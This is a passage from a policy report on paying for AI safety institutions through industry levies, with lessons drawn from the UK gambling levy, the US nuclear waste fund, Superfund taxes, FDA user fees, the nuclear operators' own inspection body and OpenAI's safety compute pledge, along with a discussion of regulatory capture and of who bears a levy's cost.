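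The source of the donations also made them less useful. Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Levy on Gambling Operators* (2023) records that the National Health Service (NHS) ended all its arrangements with organisations that took money directly from gambling operators, and that some researchers refused such money because they feared it would compromise them. The duty to donate ended on 31 March 2025, and the compulsory levy began on 6 April, according to the Gambling Commission's *Annual report 2024 to 2025*.

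Most operators pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, which is the stakes they take minus the winnings they pay out. The table gives the official rates from *Statutory gambling levy* and the amount due on a yield of £100 million.

| Type of operator or licence | Rate | Levy on a yield of £100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Online operators and gambling software | 1.1% | £1.1 million |
| Land-based casinos and betting shops | 0.5% | £500,000 |
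| On-course bookmakers, adult gaming centres and land-based bingo | 0.2% | £200,000 |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting and gaming-machine licences | 0.1% | £100,000 |

Lotteries other than the National Lottery, which is exempt, also pay 0.1 per cent, but on a different base. Online operators pay a higher rate because some online products are linked to higher rates of problem gambling, and because casinos and shops cost more to run. Murray (2025) told Parliament in *Gambling* that online and other remote licence holders supplied about 83 per cent of the first year's money.

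Operators pay by 1 October, based on the previous year's yield, so there are no forecasts to correct afterwards. The government first proposed exempting operators with a yield below £500,000, but this would have exempted roughly 80 per cent of licence holders. It decided instead to exempt only bills of £10 or less.

#### More money than the target

The government wanted the gambling levy to raise £90 million to £100 million a year. It based this target on what comparable services cost in other areas of health, and conceded that it lacked the evidence to work out how much gambling-harm services needed. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, about a fifth more than the top of the range.

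Treatment receives 50 per cent of the money, prevention 30 per cent and research 20 per cent. On £120 million, that is £60 million, £36 million and £24 million. The government had planned on up to about £50 million for treatment. Treatment gets the extra £10 million because gambling companies won more from their customers, whether or not more people sought help.

The government said its £100 million target would effectively double the money from donations. Lord Foster of Bath, a Liberal Democrat who campaigns for gambling reform, told the House of Lords that £100 million was "more or less comparable" with the donations (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 12th February 2025*, 2025). The industry's figures support the government's claim. Its trade body, the Betting and Gaming Council, counted just over £170 million in donations over four years, or about £43 million a year (SBC News, *DCMS settles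 RET Levy orders and activates stake limits*, 2024).

#### Who decides how to spend it

The Gambling Commission collects the levy and passes it on but does not choose how to divide it. In *Distribution*, its advice to ministers, the Commission said it should not help set the levy or decide where the money went, because it expected to receive some of the research funding itself. A safety institute that also collected a levy would have the same conflict of interest.

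The Department for Culture, Media and Sport and the Treasury fixed the first year's shares. In later years, a board of officials from four departments and the Scottish and Welsh governments confirms the allocations, and the culture secretary and the Treasury must give final approval. Public bodies then choose the projects. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, handles most of the research money. In England, NHS England commissions treatment and the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), part of the health department, handles prevention.

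The Gambling Act restricts the money to gambling harm and the Commission's licensing objectives. However, the regulations that created the levy do not include the 50, 30 and 20 per cent shares, so ministers could change them without asking Parliament to amend the regulations. A safety levy with the same structure could legally move money from testing dangerous models to, say, public education about AI. Legislators who want to protect the division should put it in the statute.

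The levy may also replace existing public spending. Before the levy, NHS England's specialist gambling clinics cost about £7 million a year, and the levy is now meant to cover them. Unless the NHS spends the £7 million it saves on other gambling services, this part of the levy relieves the health budget and adds no treatment. Gambling charities may also lose another source of money. Operators that broke the rules sometimes paid settlements to socially responsible causes, but PressGiochi's *UK, Gambling Commission* (2026) reports that the regulator will now send these payments to the Consolidated Fund, the government's general account. The regulator wanted to avoid a second funding system alongside the levy.

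#### A levy that started before its spending plan

Ministers chose OHID to lead on prevention less than two months before the levy began. In the same Lords debate, Baroness Armstrong claimed that only three people in the health department still worked for OHID. She was a former trustee of GambleAware, the charity that distributed most of the donated money. She also feared that the NHS would spend all the money on its own clinics unless someone checked. At the time, charities provided around 90 per cent of treatment and support in England.

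Operators had to pay by October 2025, but grants for prevention were not due to reach English charities until April 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 2nd December 2025* (2025). NHS England also began commissioning under the levy that April. GamCare, the largest frontline charity, built a £16 million reserve to protect its services during the change, according to SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026). Smaller bodies had much smaller reserves. Lord Foster said that Gordon Moody, which runs residential treatment, had enough for only three months.

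Some charities bid for levy money and failed. Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* describes a stopgap fund that offered them up to three months of their previous grants. An opinion article, LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), argues that the new system shut out some independent charities focused on public health. That doesn't show that the commissioners chose badly, since any selection disappoints someone. But charities that didn't know until spring whether they could pay their staff that summer had good reason to object to the timetable.

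A safety levy could easily repeat this mistake, because small research groups also depend on one grant after another. Before the first bill goes out, the law should require a published spending plan that names who will award the money, how much each kind of work will receive and when grants will start. Payers and the public also need to see the results. Murray (2026), in *Gambling*, promised the first annual report on the gambling levy's spending for the summer of 2026, more than a year after that levy began.

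### The Nuclear Waste Fund

The American fund for nuclear waste failed even though it had a plan from the start. In 1982 Congress promised the owners of nuclear power stations that the federal government would begin collecting and burying their spent fuel by 31 January 1998. In return, the owners would pay a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold. The stations produced roughly 750 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the fee came to about $750 million a year.

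The fund now holds more than $40 billion, much of it interest, but the country has no permanent repository for the fuel. In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to investigate only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and Nevada's politicians fought the plan for decades. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department had spent nearly $15 billion on the project. The money came from both the fund and the defence budget. In 2010 the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application for a licence to build the repository, and Congress soon stopped paying for the work.

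Federal budget rules made the fund hard to use even while the project was active. The fees automatically reduced the federal deficit, but any spending from the fund needed an annual appropriation and counted towards the limits on ordinary programmes. To give the repository another $500 million, Congress had to take $500 million from something else under the same limit, even though the fund had billions of dollars unspent. In 2012, a federal commission on nuclear waste recommended giving the programme direct access to the fees.

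Direct access to the fund might have kept the engineers working, but it would not have ended Nevada's opposition. The fund is therefore weaker evidence for automatic release than the size of its balance suggests. A safety institution would face much less local resistance because no town would have to accept dangerous waste, but the same budget rules would apply to it. If Congress set up a federal safety levy, it should let the institution spend the receipts without a further vote and count the income and spending together, so that testing paid for by developers does not displace other spending.

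#### The court order

The 1982 law required the energy secretary to check every year whether the fee matched the cost of disposal. State utility regulators and the nuclear industry sued, arguing that the department could not justify charging for a repository it had abandoned. The department's estimate of the fund's eventual balance ranged from a deficit of about $2 trillion to a surplus of nearly $5 trillion. A federal appeals court ruled that this range was useless for setting a fee. In November 2013 it ordered the secretary to propose to Congress cutting the fee to zero, and the department stopped charging it in May 2014.

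The order did not return the money that the industry's customers had already paid into the fund for disposal. Meanwhile, power companies sued the government for the cost of storing fuel that it should have started collecting in 1998. Taxpayers have paid more than $10 billion in damages because the courts would not let the government use the fund.

The annual check was useful because it gave payers a way to stop a charge that was funding nothing. A safety levy could have a simpler version that needs no lawsuit. If the institution costs $90 million a year, the law could suspend the levy whenever the account holds more than $90 million unspent. The government would then have a reason to release the money, since hoarding it would cut off the income.

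### The Superfund taxes

The taxes that funded Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up badly contaminated land, had the opposite problem and ended while much work remained. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes polluters pay for a clean-up when it can. Congress created a trust fund in 1980 for sites whose polluters had disappeared or gone bankrupt, and financed it with taxes on crude oil and certain chemicals. It later added a small tax on the income of larger companies. Oil and chemical companies paid whether or not they had contaminated any of the sites, much as an AI developer would pay a safety levy without having caused an accident.

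The taxes expired at the end of 1995. Politicians disagreed about how to reform the wider programme, and Congress did not renew the taxes. Clean-ups continued because the fund had several billion dollars in reserve. That money ran out in about 2003, and general taxation then paid for most of the work.

The GAO found that the programme's inflation-adjusted annual funding fell from about $2 billion in fiscal 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013. Over the same period, the number of non-federal sites where the EPA finished building the clean-up works each year fell by 84 per cent. The lapse of the taxes can't explain all of this. Many of the remaining sites were larger and more complicated, and Congress could have replaced the lost income in full but chose not to. Any institution that goes back to competing for general funds runs the same risk.

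Congress restored the chemical taxes in the infrastructure law of November 2021, at twice the old rates starting in July 2022. It restored the oil tax in the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, at 16.4 cents a barrel starting in January 2023, up from 9.7 cents. The oil tax now rises with inflation and has no expiry date, but the chemical taxes are due to expire again at the end of 2031.

This time Congress let the EPA spend the previous year's tax receipts without a new appropriation. Soon afterwards it cut the programme's regular appropriation from about $1.28 billion in fiscal 2023 to about $540 million in fiscal 2024. The programme still had more money overall because the tax receipts exceeded $1 billion, but about $740 million of those receipts only replaced the cut. Automatic release protected the tax money but did not stop Congress from substituting it for regular funding, so a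 safety levy meant to pay for extra work would also need a floor on regular funding.

A fixed expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a safety levy, but it also lets any group able to block a vote end the levy without persuading a majority. It would be better to require a review after five years, as Britain has promised for its gambling levy, and let the charge continue unless the legislature votes to stop it. The limit on unspent money would deal with a levy that had outlived its use. A reserve worth a year's spending would also help, since Superfund's reserve kept clean-ups going for years after its taxes ended.

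### The argument over earmarking

Many economists would object to all these safeguards because they dislike earmarking itself. In their view, a government should spend each extra dollar where it does the most good, and an earmark stops it from moving money when needs change. If another $10 million would save more lives in vaccination than in AI testing, a government can't move the money to vaccination if it is earmarked for testing.

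Another objection is that an earmark is either pointless or harmful. If the legislature would have given the institution $90 million anyway, a $90 million earmark changes nothing. If it would have chosen $50 million, the earmark forces it to spend the other $40 million on something it considers less worthwhile. An institution with a protected income also has less need to show every year that it spends the money well.

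Finance ministries have often resisted earmarks for these reasons, and have sometimes spent earmarked money on other things. Britain once put the duties that motorists paid into a Road Fund reserved for roads. In the 1920s Winston Churchill, as Chancellor of the Exchequer, took money from the fund to help balance the general budget.

The objections depend on legislators dividing a general budget sensibly, and there is reason to doubt that they will do so for safety. Voters don't see the disasters that a testing institute prevents, so few of them will defend its budget. Superfund's funding fell by almost half after the programme came to rely on general taxation, even though the contaminated land was easy to see. An earmark is partly a promise that today's legislature makes on behalf of future ones, which may care less about the problem.

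The economist James Buchanan argued in *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes* (1963) that when each service has its own tax, voters can see what it costs and decide whether they want more or less of it. In a general budget, they have to accept or reject a large bundle of spending. His argument applies only loosely to a safety levy, because a few companies would pay it and everyone would benefit. Most voters would therefore have little reason to object if it were too high.

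Earmarking can also make companies more willing to pay. The Betting and Gaming Council supported a compulsory gambling levy, provided it was fair and did not lead to job losses. Its largest members were already giving money, so they stood to gain from a charge that less generous competitors couldn't avoid. AI developers that already pay for outside safety research might see a levy the same way. They would probably be much less keen on a tax that the government could spend on anything.

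The case against earmarking gets stronger as the levy gets larger. If a third of a $90 million earmark turns out to be unneeded, the government wastes $30 million, which is a tolerable price for keeping testers at work through a bad budget year. But reserving all $20 billion from a 20 per cent profits levy for safety may set aside more than the institutions can use while hospitals lack money. A legislature that wanted the larger tax could reserve only the institutions' approved budgets, pay those first and send the rest to the treasury.

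## Whether a safety body can be independent of the industry that pays for it

A safety institution can soften its work to please the companies that fund it, even if they always pay in full and on time. Economists use the term regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because an official who knows that a harsh report could shrink next year's budget may write a milder one.

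### How payment gives companies influence

If five developers each voluntarily give a testing institute $4 million a year, any developer that dislikes a report can stop paying and cut the institute's income by a fifth. The developer may never need to threaten this, because the staff can work out which findings would put that money at risk. A compulsory levy removes the danger, since each developer owes its $4 million whatever the institute reports about its model.

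The levy has to go to a body that the company did not choose. Developers that pick their own auditors can switch to others, so auditors have a reason to compete by being easy to satisfy.

If a legislature has to renew a levy every few years, companies that cannot individually refuse to pay may be able to block the levy as a group. The legislature will usually want their agreement before renewing it, because they have the most reason to lobby against it. The companies can then offer to support a larger budget in return for quicker or narrower tests.

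A levy also leaves the institution dependent on a few payers. If New York divided its costs among developers in proportion to revenue, one large conglomerate could easily owe most of the assessment. The company could not lawfully withhold the money while it operated in New York, but it could warn that it might leave. If it left, the remaining developers would have to cover its share.

A levy also doesn't stop staff from moving between the safety institution and the industry. People who can test a frontier model can usually earn more by building one, and a tester who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to offend it. A tester recruited from a developer may be too ready to trust former colleagues. People move between regulators and companies in other industries too. Scott Gottlieb left his post as head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in April 2019 and joined the board of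 the drug company Pfizer two months later. A levy might help a little if it let the institution pay better salaries.

Companies can also influence testers by controlling access to their models. The British AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so a developer could respond to a critical report by withholding its next one. Taxpayer funding doesn't solve this problem, and a levy wouldn't either.

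### The fees that drug companies pay

Since 1992, the FDA has charged drug companies for reviewing their products. At the time, patients and companies complained that new medicines took too long to approve. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the agency collect fees and hire more reviewers, and in return the agency committed to performance goals, as the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* explains.

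In fiscal 2026 companies paid the FDA $4,682,003 for each drug application with clinical data, about 9 per cent more than the year before. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* also lists a programme fee of $442,213. The FDA collected $1.458 billion in prescription drug fees in fiscal 2025, spent $1.360 billion and carried forward $414 million, enough to cover nearly four months of spending at that rate.

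Industry fees paid for about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on new drug reviews in 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The share has probably grown since. Alliance for Patient Access' *FDA User Fee Programs* (2025), a leaflet that also covers fees for generic and biosimilar drugs, puts it at about 75 per cent of programme costs in fiscal 2023. Industry fees supply a little under half of the budget of the whole agency, which also regulates food and medical devices.

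#### The negotiation every five years

A drug company cannot punish the FDA by refusing to pay, because it needs the agency's approval to sell its drug. But Congress authorises the fees for only five years at a time, and the current authorisation expires on 30 September 2027. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade body, points out that the FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees if Congress fails to renew it. The agency therefore has a strong reason to reach a deal with the industry well before that date.

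The deal is a commitment letter that sets out what the FDA will do with the money. Negotiators needed 127 sessions to agree on the latest one, according to Orelli (2026) in *BIO 2026*, and the FDA's minutes show the two sides revising the text together. The FDA met separately with patient and consumer groups. At the sixth of these meetings, in April 2026, the groups raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data (FDA, 2026). The seventh lasted half an hour, and FDA officials used it to confirm that the talks with industry had ended. The 127 sessions may include small technical groups, so the comparison with seven meetings is rough, but only the companies negotiated the text with the FDA.

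The industry has also used the talks to change policies that have little to do with review times. The FDA had proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that first tested a drug in humans abroad. By April 2026 the draft agreement instead offered a $2 million fee cut to companies that ran their first human trials in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026).

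The FDA's slides for its *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* describe fees as paying for "services that directly benefit fee payers". This reasonably describes a drug review, since the company gets a decision on its product. It would be a poor principle for a safety institute, because developers would gladly pay for a quick certificate, while the public may benefit more from research into how their models fail.

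Congress still has the final say. According to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, the FDA published the proposed letter in August 2026, invited public comments until 16 October and must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027. Legislators can rewrite the deal, but that would reopen more than a year of negotiation only months before the expiry date.

#### Deadlines and later safety problems

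The drug companies mainly wanted faster reviews. Since 1997 the FDA has aimed to review most new drugs within 10 months, down from 12. It has six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement or treat a condition with no satisfactory alternative. It must meet the deadline for nine out of ten applications, and missing that target could put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk.

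Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined how the deadlines affected 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, they estimated the rate at which the FDA approved drugs still waiting. For priority drugs under the fee system, the rate in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, was about eight times the rate in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the fee system, approvals did not bunch in the sixth month.

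The researchers then looked at later safety problems among 337 drugs from the fee era. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time, adjusting for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same condition and the company's experience. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label. At that ratio, if 5 per cent of the other drugs received such a warning, about 15 per cent of the drugs approved just before a deadline would. Drugs approved just before a deadline also had 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons.

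These results depend on small numbers of drugs. In an earlier study, from 2008, Carpenter and two colleagues found severe safety problems in 14 per cent of drugs approved near a deadline and 3 per cent of the others. The FDA pointed out mistakes, and Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings. The corrected figures were 15 per cent of 88 drugs (about 13) and 5 per cent of 226 (about 11). CTV News reports that the FDA's own count also showed more withdrawals among drugs approved just before a deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant.

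Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's drug chief, said that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always reject it. A rejection also meets the deadline, so the FDA never has to approve a doubtful drug to protect its fees. Reviewers may also leave the hardest cases until last, and those drugs might have caused more problems under any timetable. Adjusting for disease and novelty can capture only part of that difficulty. Regulators in other countries also hurry to approve drugs before holidays and the end of the year, so fees don't explain all of the rush.

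Carpenter and colleagues plausibly suggest that the cause lies in the last stage of the review, when officials settle the label's warnings and the plans for managing a drug's risks. A recent literature review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, calls the finding "a potential link" between deadlines and the quality of decisions. That caution seems right, because the evidence is good that deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs, but weaker that they made the drugs more dangerous.

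The industry paid for a timetable that applied to every company, which is harder to notice than favouritism towards one. Companies pay standard fees, and the studies do not suggest that reviewers were more lenient with those that paid more.

A safety levy could create the same pressure if an institute had to finish nine out of ten tests within 30 days to keep its money. Testers who noticed something strange on day 28 would have to choose between investigating it and protecting the budget. If they missed the deadline, they would have a reason to put that model aside and work on the next one, because the late test could no longer count toward the target.

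#### The lives that faster reviews saved

Patients can also die because a drug review is slow. BIO says the fees have largely eliminated the "drug lag", the extra time Americans used to wait for new medicines. The FDA reports that average approval times have fallen since 1992.

In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that quicker access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs approved under the fee system and later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may do more good than harm.

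However, the fees brought more reviewers as well as deadlines, so any improvement may not be due to the deadlines. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter's earlier team argued that relying more on staffing and less on deadlines would make reviews just as efficient without adding to the risk. A safety levy could likewise pay for more testers without setting deadlines.

Delay would also usually do less harm with AI than with medicine. If a government held back a new chatbot for a month, most users could keep using the old one, while a patient with an untreatable cancer has no older drug to take. A missed danger in an AI model could also hurt people who never chose to use it. The argument for speed is stronger for a model that finds new medicines or protects hospitals from hackers, so testers would need some way to test urgent models first.

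The fees also did not protect the FDA from its own government. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, a medical paper that raises concerns about drug monitoring, reports that the agency cut about 3,500 positions in April 2025, affecting more than one in six employees. A safety institution may need as much protection from ministers as from companies.

### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

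American nuclear operators fund and run their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, inspects the same plants for compliance with the law, while INPO judges them against standards that often go further. INPO describes its work in a chapter of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*.

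All 22 of INPO's members have some say in how it is run, and several of their chief executives sit on its board alongside INPO's chief executive. Each year the board approves the members' dues, which supply most of INPO's budget of about $110 million. The dues average at most $5 million per member, though the amount depends on how many sites and reactors each one has. About a third of the technical staff are on loan for 18 to 24 months, mostly from American operators. INPO also expected to borrow about 650 people for shorter assignments in 2025.

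INPO can put real pressure on its members, even though they control its budget and supply many of its inspectors, an arrangement that on paper invites capture. It gives them written reports and an overall numerical score, and the results affect their insurance rates. If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO can take the matter to the company's board and eventually suspend its membership. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured.

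Devanney also emphasises the Price-Anderson Act, which makes operators share the cost of a serious accident at any American plant. Because an accident at a badly run plant could cost its competitors a lot of money, they have good reason to want strict inspections. They can also save money by running their own plants safely. The power company Entergy found in data from 1997 to 1999 that plants with fewer safety violations ran closer to full capacity and cost less to operate, according to ISHN's *Safety pays in the nuclear industry*.

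INPO credits the industry's efforts, with INPO's support, for large improvements over 45 years. The typical plant is now available to produce more than 93 per cent of its maximum output, and radiation doses and workplace accidents are near record lows. But the NRC regulated the plants throughout that period, and the operators had their own financial reasons to improve, so these trends cannot show how much INPO contributed. INPO also reports that emergency reactor shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, and that the industry is struggling to halve the number of serious events from its 2021 level.

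Outsiders can't easily judge INPO because it keeps its plant reports confidential. INPO argues that employees speak more frankly when they know their comments will stay private. The industry's insurer sees the reports, and INPO must make sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules. An AI testing institute might keep a newly discovered security hole secret until the developer fixed it. But if it kept everything secret, the public could not tell whether the industry had captured it.

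INPO has always had a government regulator beside it. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) noted that INPO had no legal authority over the operators and did not exist to replace the NRC, and found no evidence that the NRC used INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported that the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar body for the oil industry, and that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

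AI developers would find INPO hard to copy. OpenAI does not have to help pay for an accident at Google, and the two compete for the same customers, so each would worry about letting the other's engineers inspect its newest model. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, gave a talk on why the model works and why other industries can't replicate it, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015). A law that made developers share the cost of a catastrophe might give them the same interest in one another's safety that nuclear operators have, but would be a much bigger change than a levy.

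### Safety money that companies control

#### OpenAI's computing pledge

In 2023, OpenAI promised a team 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date", to use over four years. The team was meant to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it.

Six anonymous sources told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to that amount. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, although the team had used far less than 20 per cent. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead the team, said when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of a New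 Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1 to 2 per cent.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, the team might have received 20,000 in each of the four years, or 5,000 a year, or very few until the last year. The promise also covered only the computing that OpenAI had already secured. If the company later had a million chips, even the most generous reading would give the team 2 per cent of them.

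OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later described the commitment as covering safety work across the whole company, which would let OpenAI count many other projects towards the 20 per cent. Outsiders had no agreed definition or published accounts they could use to challenge this, and the researchers who lost out could do little except resign.

#### Donations to outside researchers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs a fund for independent safety research. The four companies and several philanthropic donors created the fund in October 2023 with just over $10 million. The forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the fund has made two rounds of grants and will spend its remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent research problems. The fund chose its latest recipients from more than 100 proposals, according to the forum's *Announcement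 of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

The fund is small, equal to about six weeks of spending by the British AI Security Institute. It has also become less independent of its donors. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, originally administered it, but Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The recipients may still do excellent and critical work. But an industry body now manages their grants, and researchers who hope for another grant know that the companies have no duty to refill the fund.

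Tom Secunda, who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg, led a $30 million gift to New York's new research centre at Binghamton University. The university says the gift covers the centre's operating costs, while public money pays for capital investment.

This seems safer than taking money from OpenAI or Anthropic, since the centre will help New York's regulator review their safety frameworks. Secunda also chairs the board of Empire AI, the consortium that New York's law exempts, according to Finger Lakes Daily News' *Binghamton University Receives Largest Academic Gift in School History*, so the centre should probably leave any evaluation of Empire AI's models to someone else. The larger worry is that the gift will run out in six years if the centre spends $5 million a year, and the developers it reviews may then be the most obvious donors. Britain's gambling charities faced similar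 doubts about their independence when they relied on gifts from the industry.

#### A legal duty to spend in-house

A law could require companies to spend a minimum amount on their own safety work, as Harari proposed. Unlike OpenAI's pledge, such a law would let a government penalise a company that failed to spend the money. The work could also be very useful, because developers have the newest models, the chips and many of the best researchers, and because some safety methods have to be part of a model's training.

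Such a duty depends heavily on the definition of safety. Suppose a developer has to spend $2 billion and already spends the following amounts each year:

| Existing work | Annual cost | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities and research on controlling models | $300 million | Counts | Counts |
| Filters that block abuse of its products | $400 million | Does not count | Counts |
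| Protection against hackers | $600 million | Does not count | Counts |
| Making answers more reliable for customers | $500 million | Does not count | Counts |
| Extra spending needed to reach $2 billion | | $1.7 billion | $200 million |

The narrow definition would require more than eight times as much new spending as the broad one. It would also leave out important work such as preventing theft, even though thieves who stole a dangerous model could remove its safeguards. A regulator could try to count only spending the company would not have made for commercial reasons, but an auditor can't see what the company would have done without the law.

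Companies relabel spending when the law rewards them for it. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied a tax break for firms whose research spending passed a threshold, and estimated that about a quarter of the research spending that firms reported was really other expenses, relabeled. Tax officials have decades of experience defining research. Safety would be harder to define because the same training can make a model both safer and more useful to customers.

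A narrow list of eligible projects and logs of the chips each project used would help, but neither would make the work independent. A company that spent the full $2 billion honestly could still choose questions unlikely to embarrass it and keep bad results private. If the law sent even a tenth of the money to an outside institution, that institution would have $200 million to study questions it chose itself.

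### Safeguards for a body that companies fund

Replacing the levy's expiry date with a regular review would also take away the industry's best chance to bargain. The legislature could go further and fix the institution's budget for several years at a time. If the law guaranteed $90 million a year, adjusted for inflation, from 2028 to 2032, a critical report in 2029 could not reduce the institution's income until 2033. FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* sets out how the agency will use its drug fees over five years. The agency updates the plan, but it still has to negotiate the next period with the companies.

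The institution could set target times for its tests as long as its income didn't depend on meeting them. Its head should be able to extend a test when something unexpected turns up. Even the drug industry's latest agreement moves a little in this direction. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) reports that the agreement would let the FDA extend a review's target date once at its discretion.

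No company that pays the levy should have a seat on the institution's board. At the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the companies that fund it make the decisions, and a council of 10 to 15 outsiders advises them. A safety institution should reverse those roles. Developers may know better than anyone why a test was badly designed, and they could explain this in an advisory group, while people with no stake in the companies decided what to test and whether to publish the results. The law should also give the institution a right of access to the models, so that a developer could not retaliate by withholding its next model.

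Dependence on one large payer needs a separate rule. A legislature could limit any company's share to, for example, 25 per cent of the budget and cover any resulting shortfall from taxes. With a $20 million budget, a conglomerate that would otherwise owe $16 million would pay $5 million, and taxpayers would pay $11 million. This would be a large concession to the conglomerate. It would be cheaper for the state to promise temporary funding only if a payer leaves, and that promise would greatly weaken any threat to leave.

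To slow the movement of staff to developers, the institution could require testers to wait six months after leaving before they join a developer they had tested, and pay their salaries during that time. If ten people left each year on salaries of $300,000, this would cost $1.5 million a year. A longer ban would protect the institution better but might put off good recruits, especially young researchers who don't want to give up a career in industry.

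The institution should publish accounts showing what each company paid, what each kind of work cost and how much money remained. It should also publish minutes of its meetings with these companies. Outsiders can criticise the FDA's negotiations partly because the agency releases the minutes, and researchers could study its deadlines because they could see when it approved each drug. An AI safety institution could allow the same scrutiny by publishing when it received each model, finished testing it and reported its findings, along with any serious problems that appeared later.

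## Who bears the cost and what it does to AI development

A developer that owes a levy can pass the cost on to customers by raising prices, to staff and suppliers by paying them less, or to shareholders by earning a smaller profit. Economists call the final division of the cost its *incidence*. People ultimately bear the burden, whoever is legally required to pay, and *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?* (Hebous and Klemm, 2026) makes this point against taxes aimed specifically at AI.

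### How buyers and sellers divide a levy

In a competitive market, the division of a small levy depends on which side can more easily walk away. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers increase their output when they receive 1 per cent more. Treating both as positive numbers, the standard formula is:

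Buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose an AI assistant costs $20 a month and the levy is 60 cents per subscription. If the supply elasticity is 2 and the demand elasticity is 0.5, buyers bear 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5), or 80 per cent, of the levy. The price rises by 48 cents, and sellers keep 12 cents less. Buyers pay 2.4 per cent more and cut their purchases by 1.2 per cent. Sellers receive 0.6 per cent less and cut their output by 1.2 per cent too, so the market balances at the new price.

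If customers had a good untaxed alternative, such as a free model on their own computers, the demand elasticity might be 8, in which case buyers would bear only 20 per cent of the levy, or 12 cents. At first, companies may bear much of the levy, because those that have already built their data centres will keep selling at a slightly lower return. Later they can build fewer data centres, which moves more of the cost to customers.

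The formula assumes no seller can set the market price, which may be wrong for the most capable models. RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* treats whether firms will charge monopoly prices for AI as one of two main unknowns in its forecasts of federal revenue.

Imagine a single company that spends $20 a month to serve each subscriber. Its most profitable price is $60, at which it has 40 million subscribers, and it loses a million of them for every dollar it adds. With a 3 per cent levy on revenue, its most profitable price rises to $60.31. The levy comes to $1.81 per subscription, of which customers pay 31 cents, or 17 per cent. The price barely rises because charging much more would still lose the company too many subscribers.

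Market power can also lead a company to raise its price by more than the charge. If the company lost 3 per cent of its subscribers for every 1 per cent rise in price, its most profitable price would be one and a half times the cost of serving each subscriber. A fixed charge of $2 per subscription would then raise the price by $3. The result depends on how customers respond at different prices, which is hard to estimate while the models and their prices keep changing.

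Some cost-recovery charges don't depend on sales, so they give developers no reason to change their prices. If New York billed each of five developers $4 million, a developer would owe the same amount whether it had a thousand subscribers or a million, and its shareholders would bear the cost. If the state instead divided a $20 million budget in proportion to revenue, at the earlier rate of 0.004 per cent, the charge on a $20 subscription would be less than a tenth of a cent.

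### What technology companies did about digital services taxes

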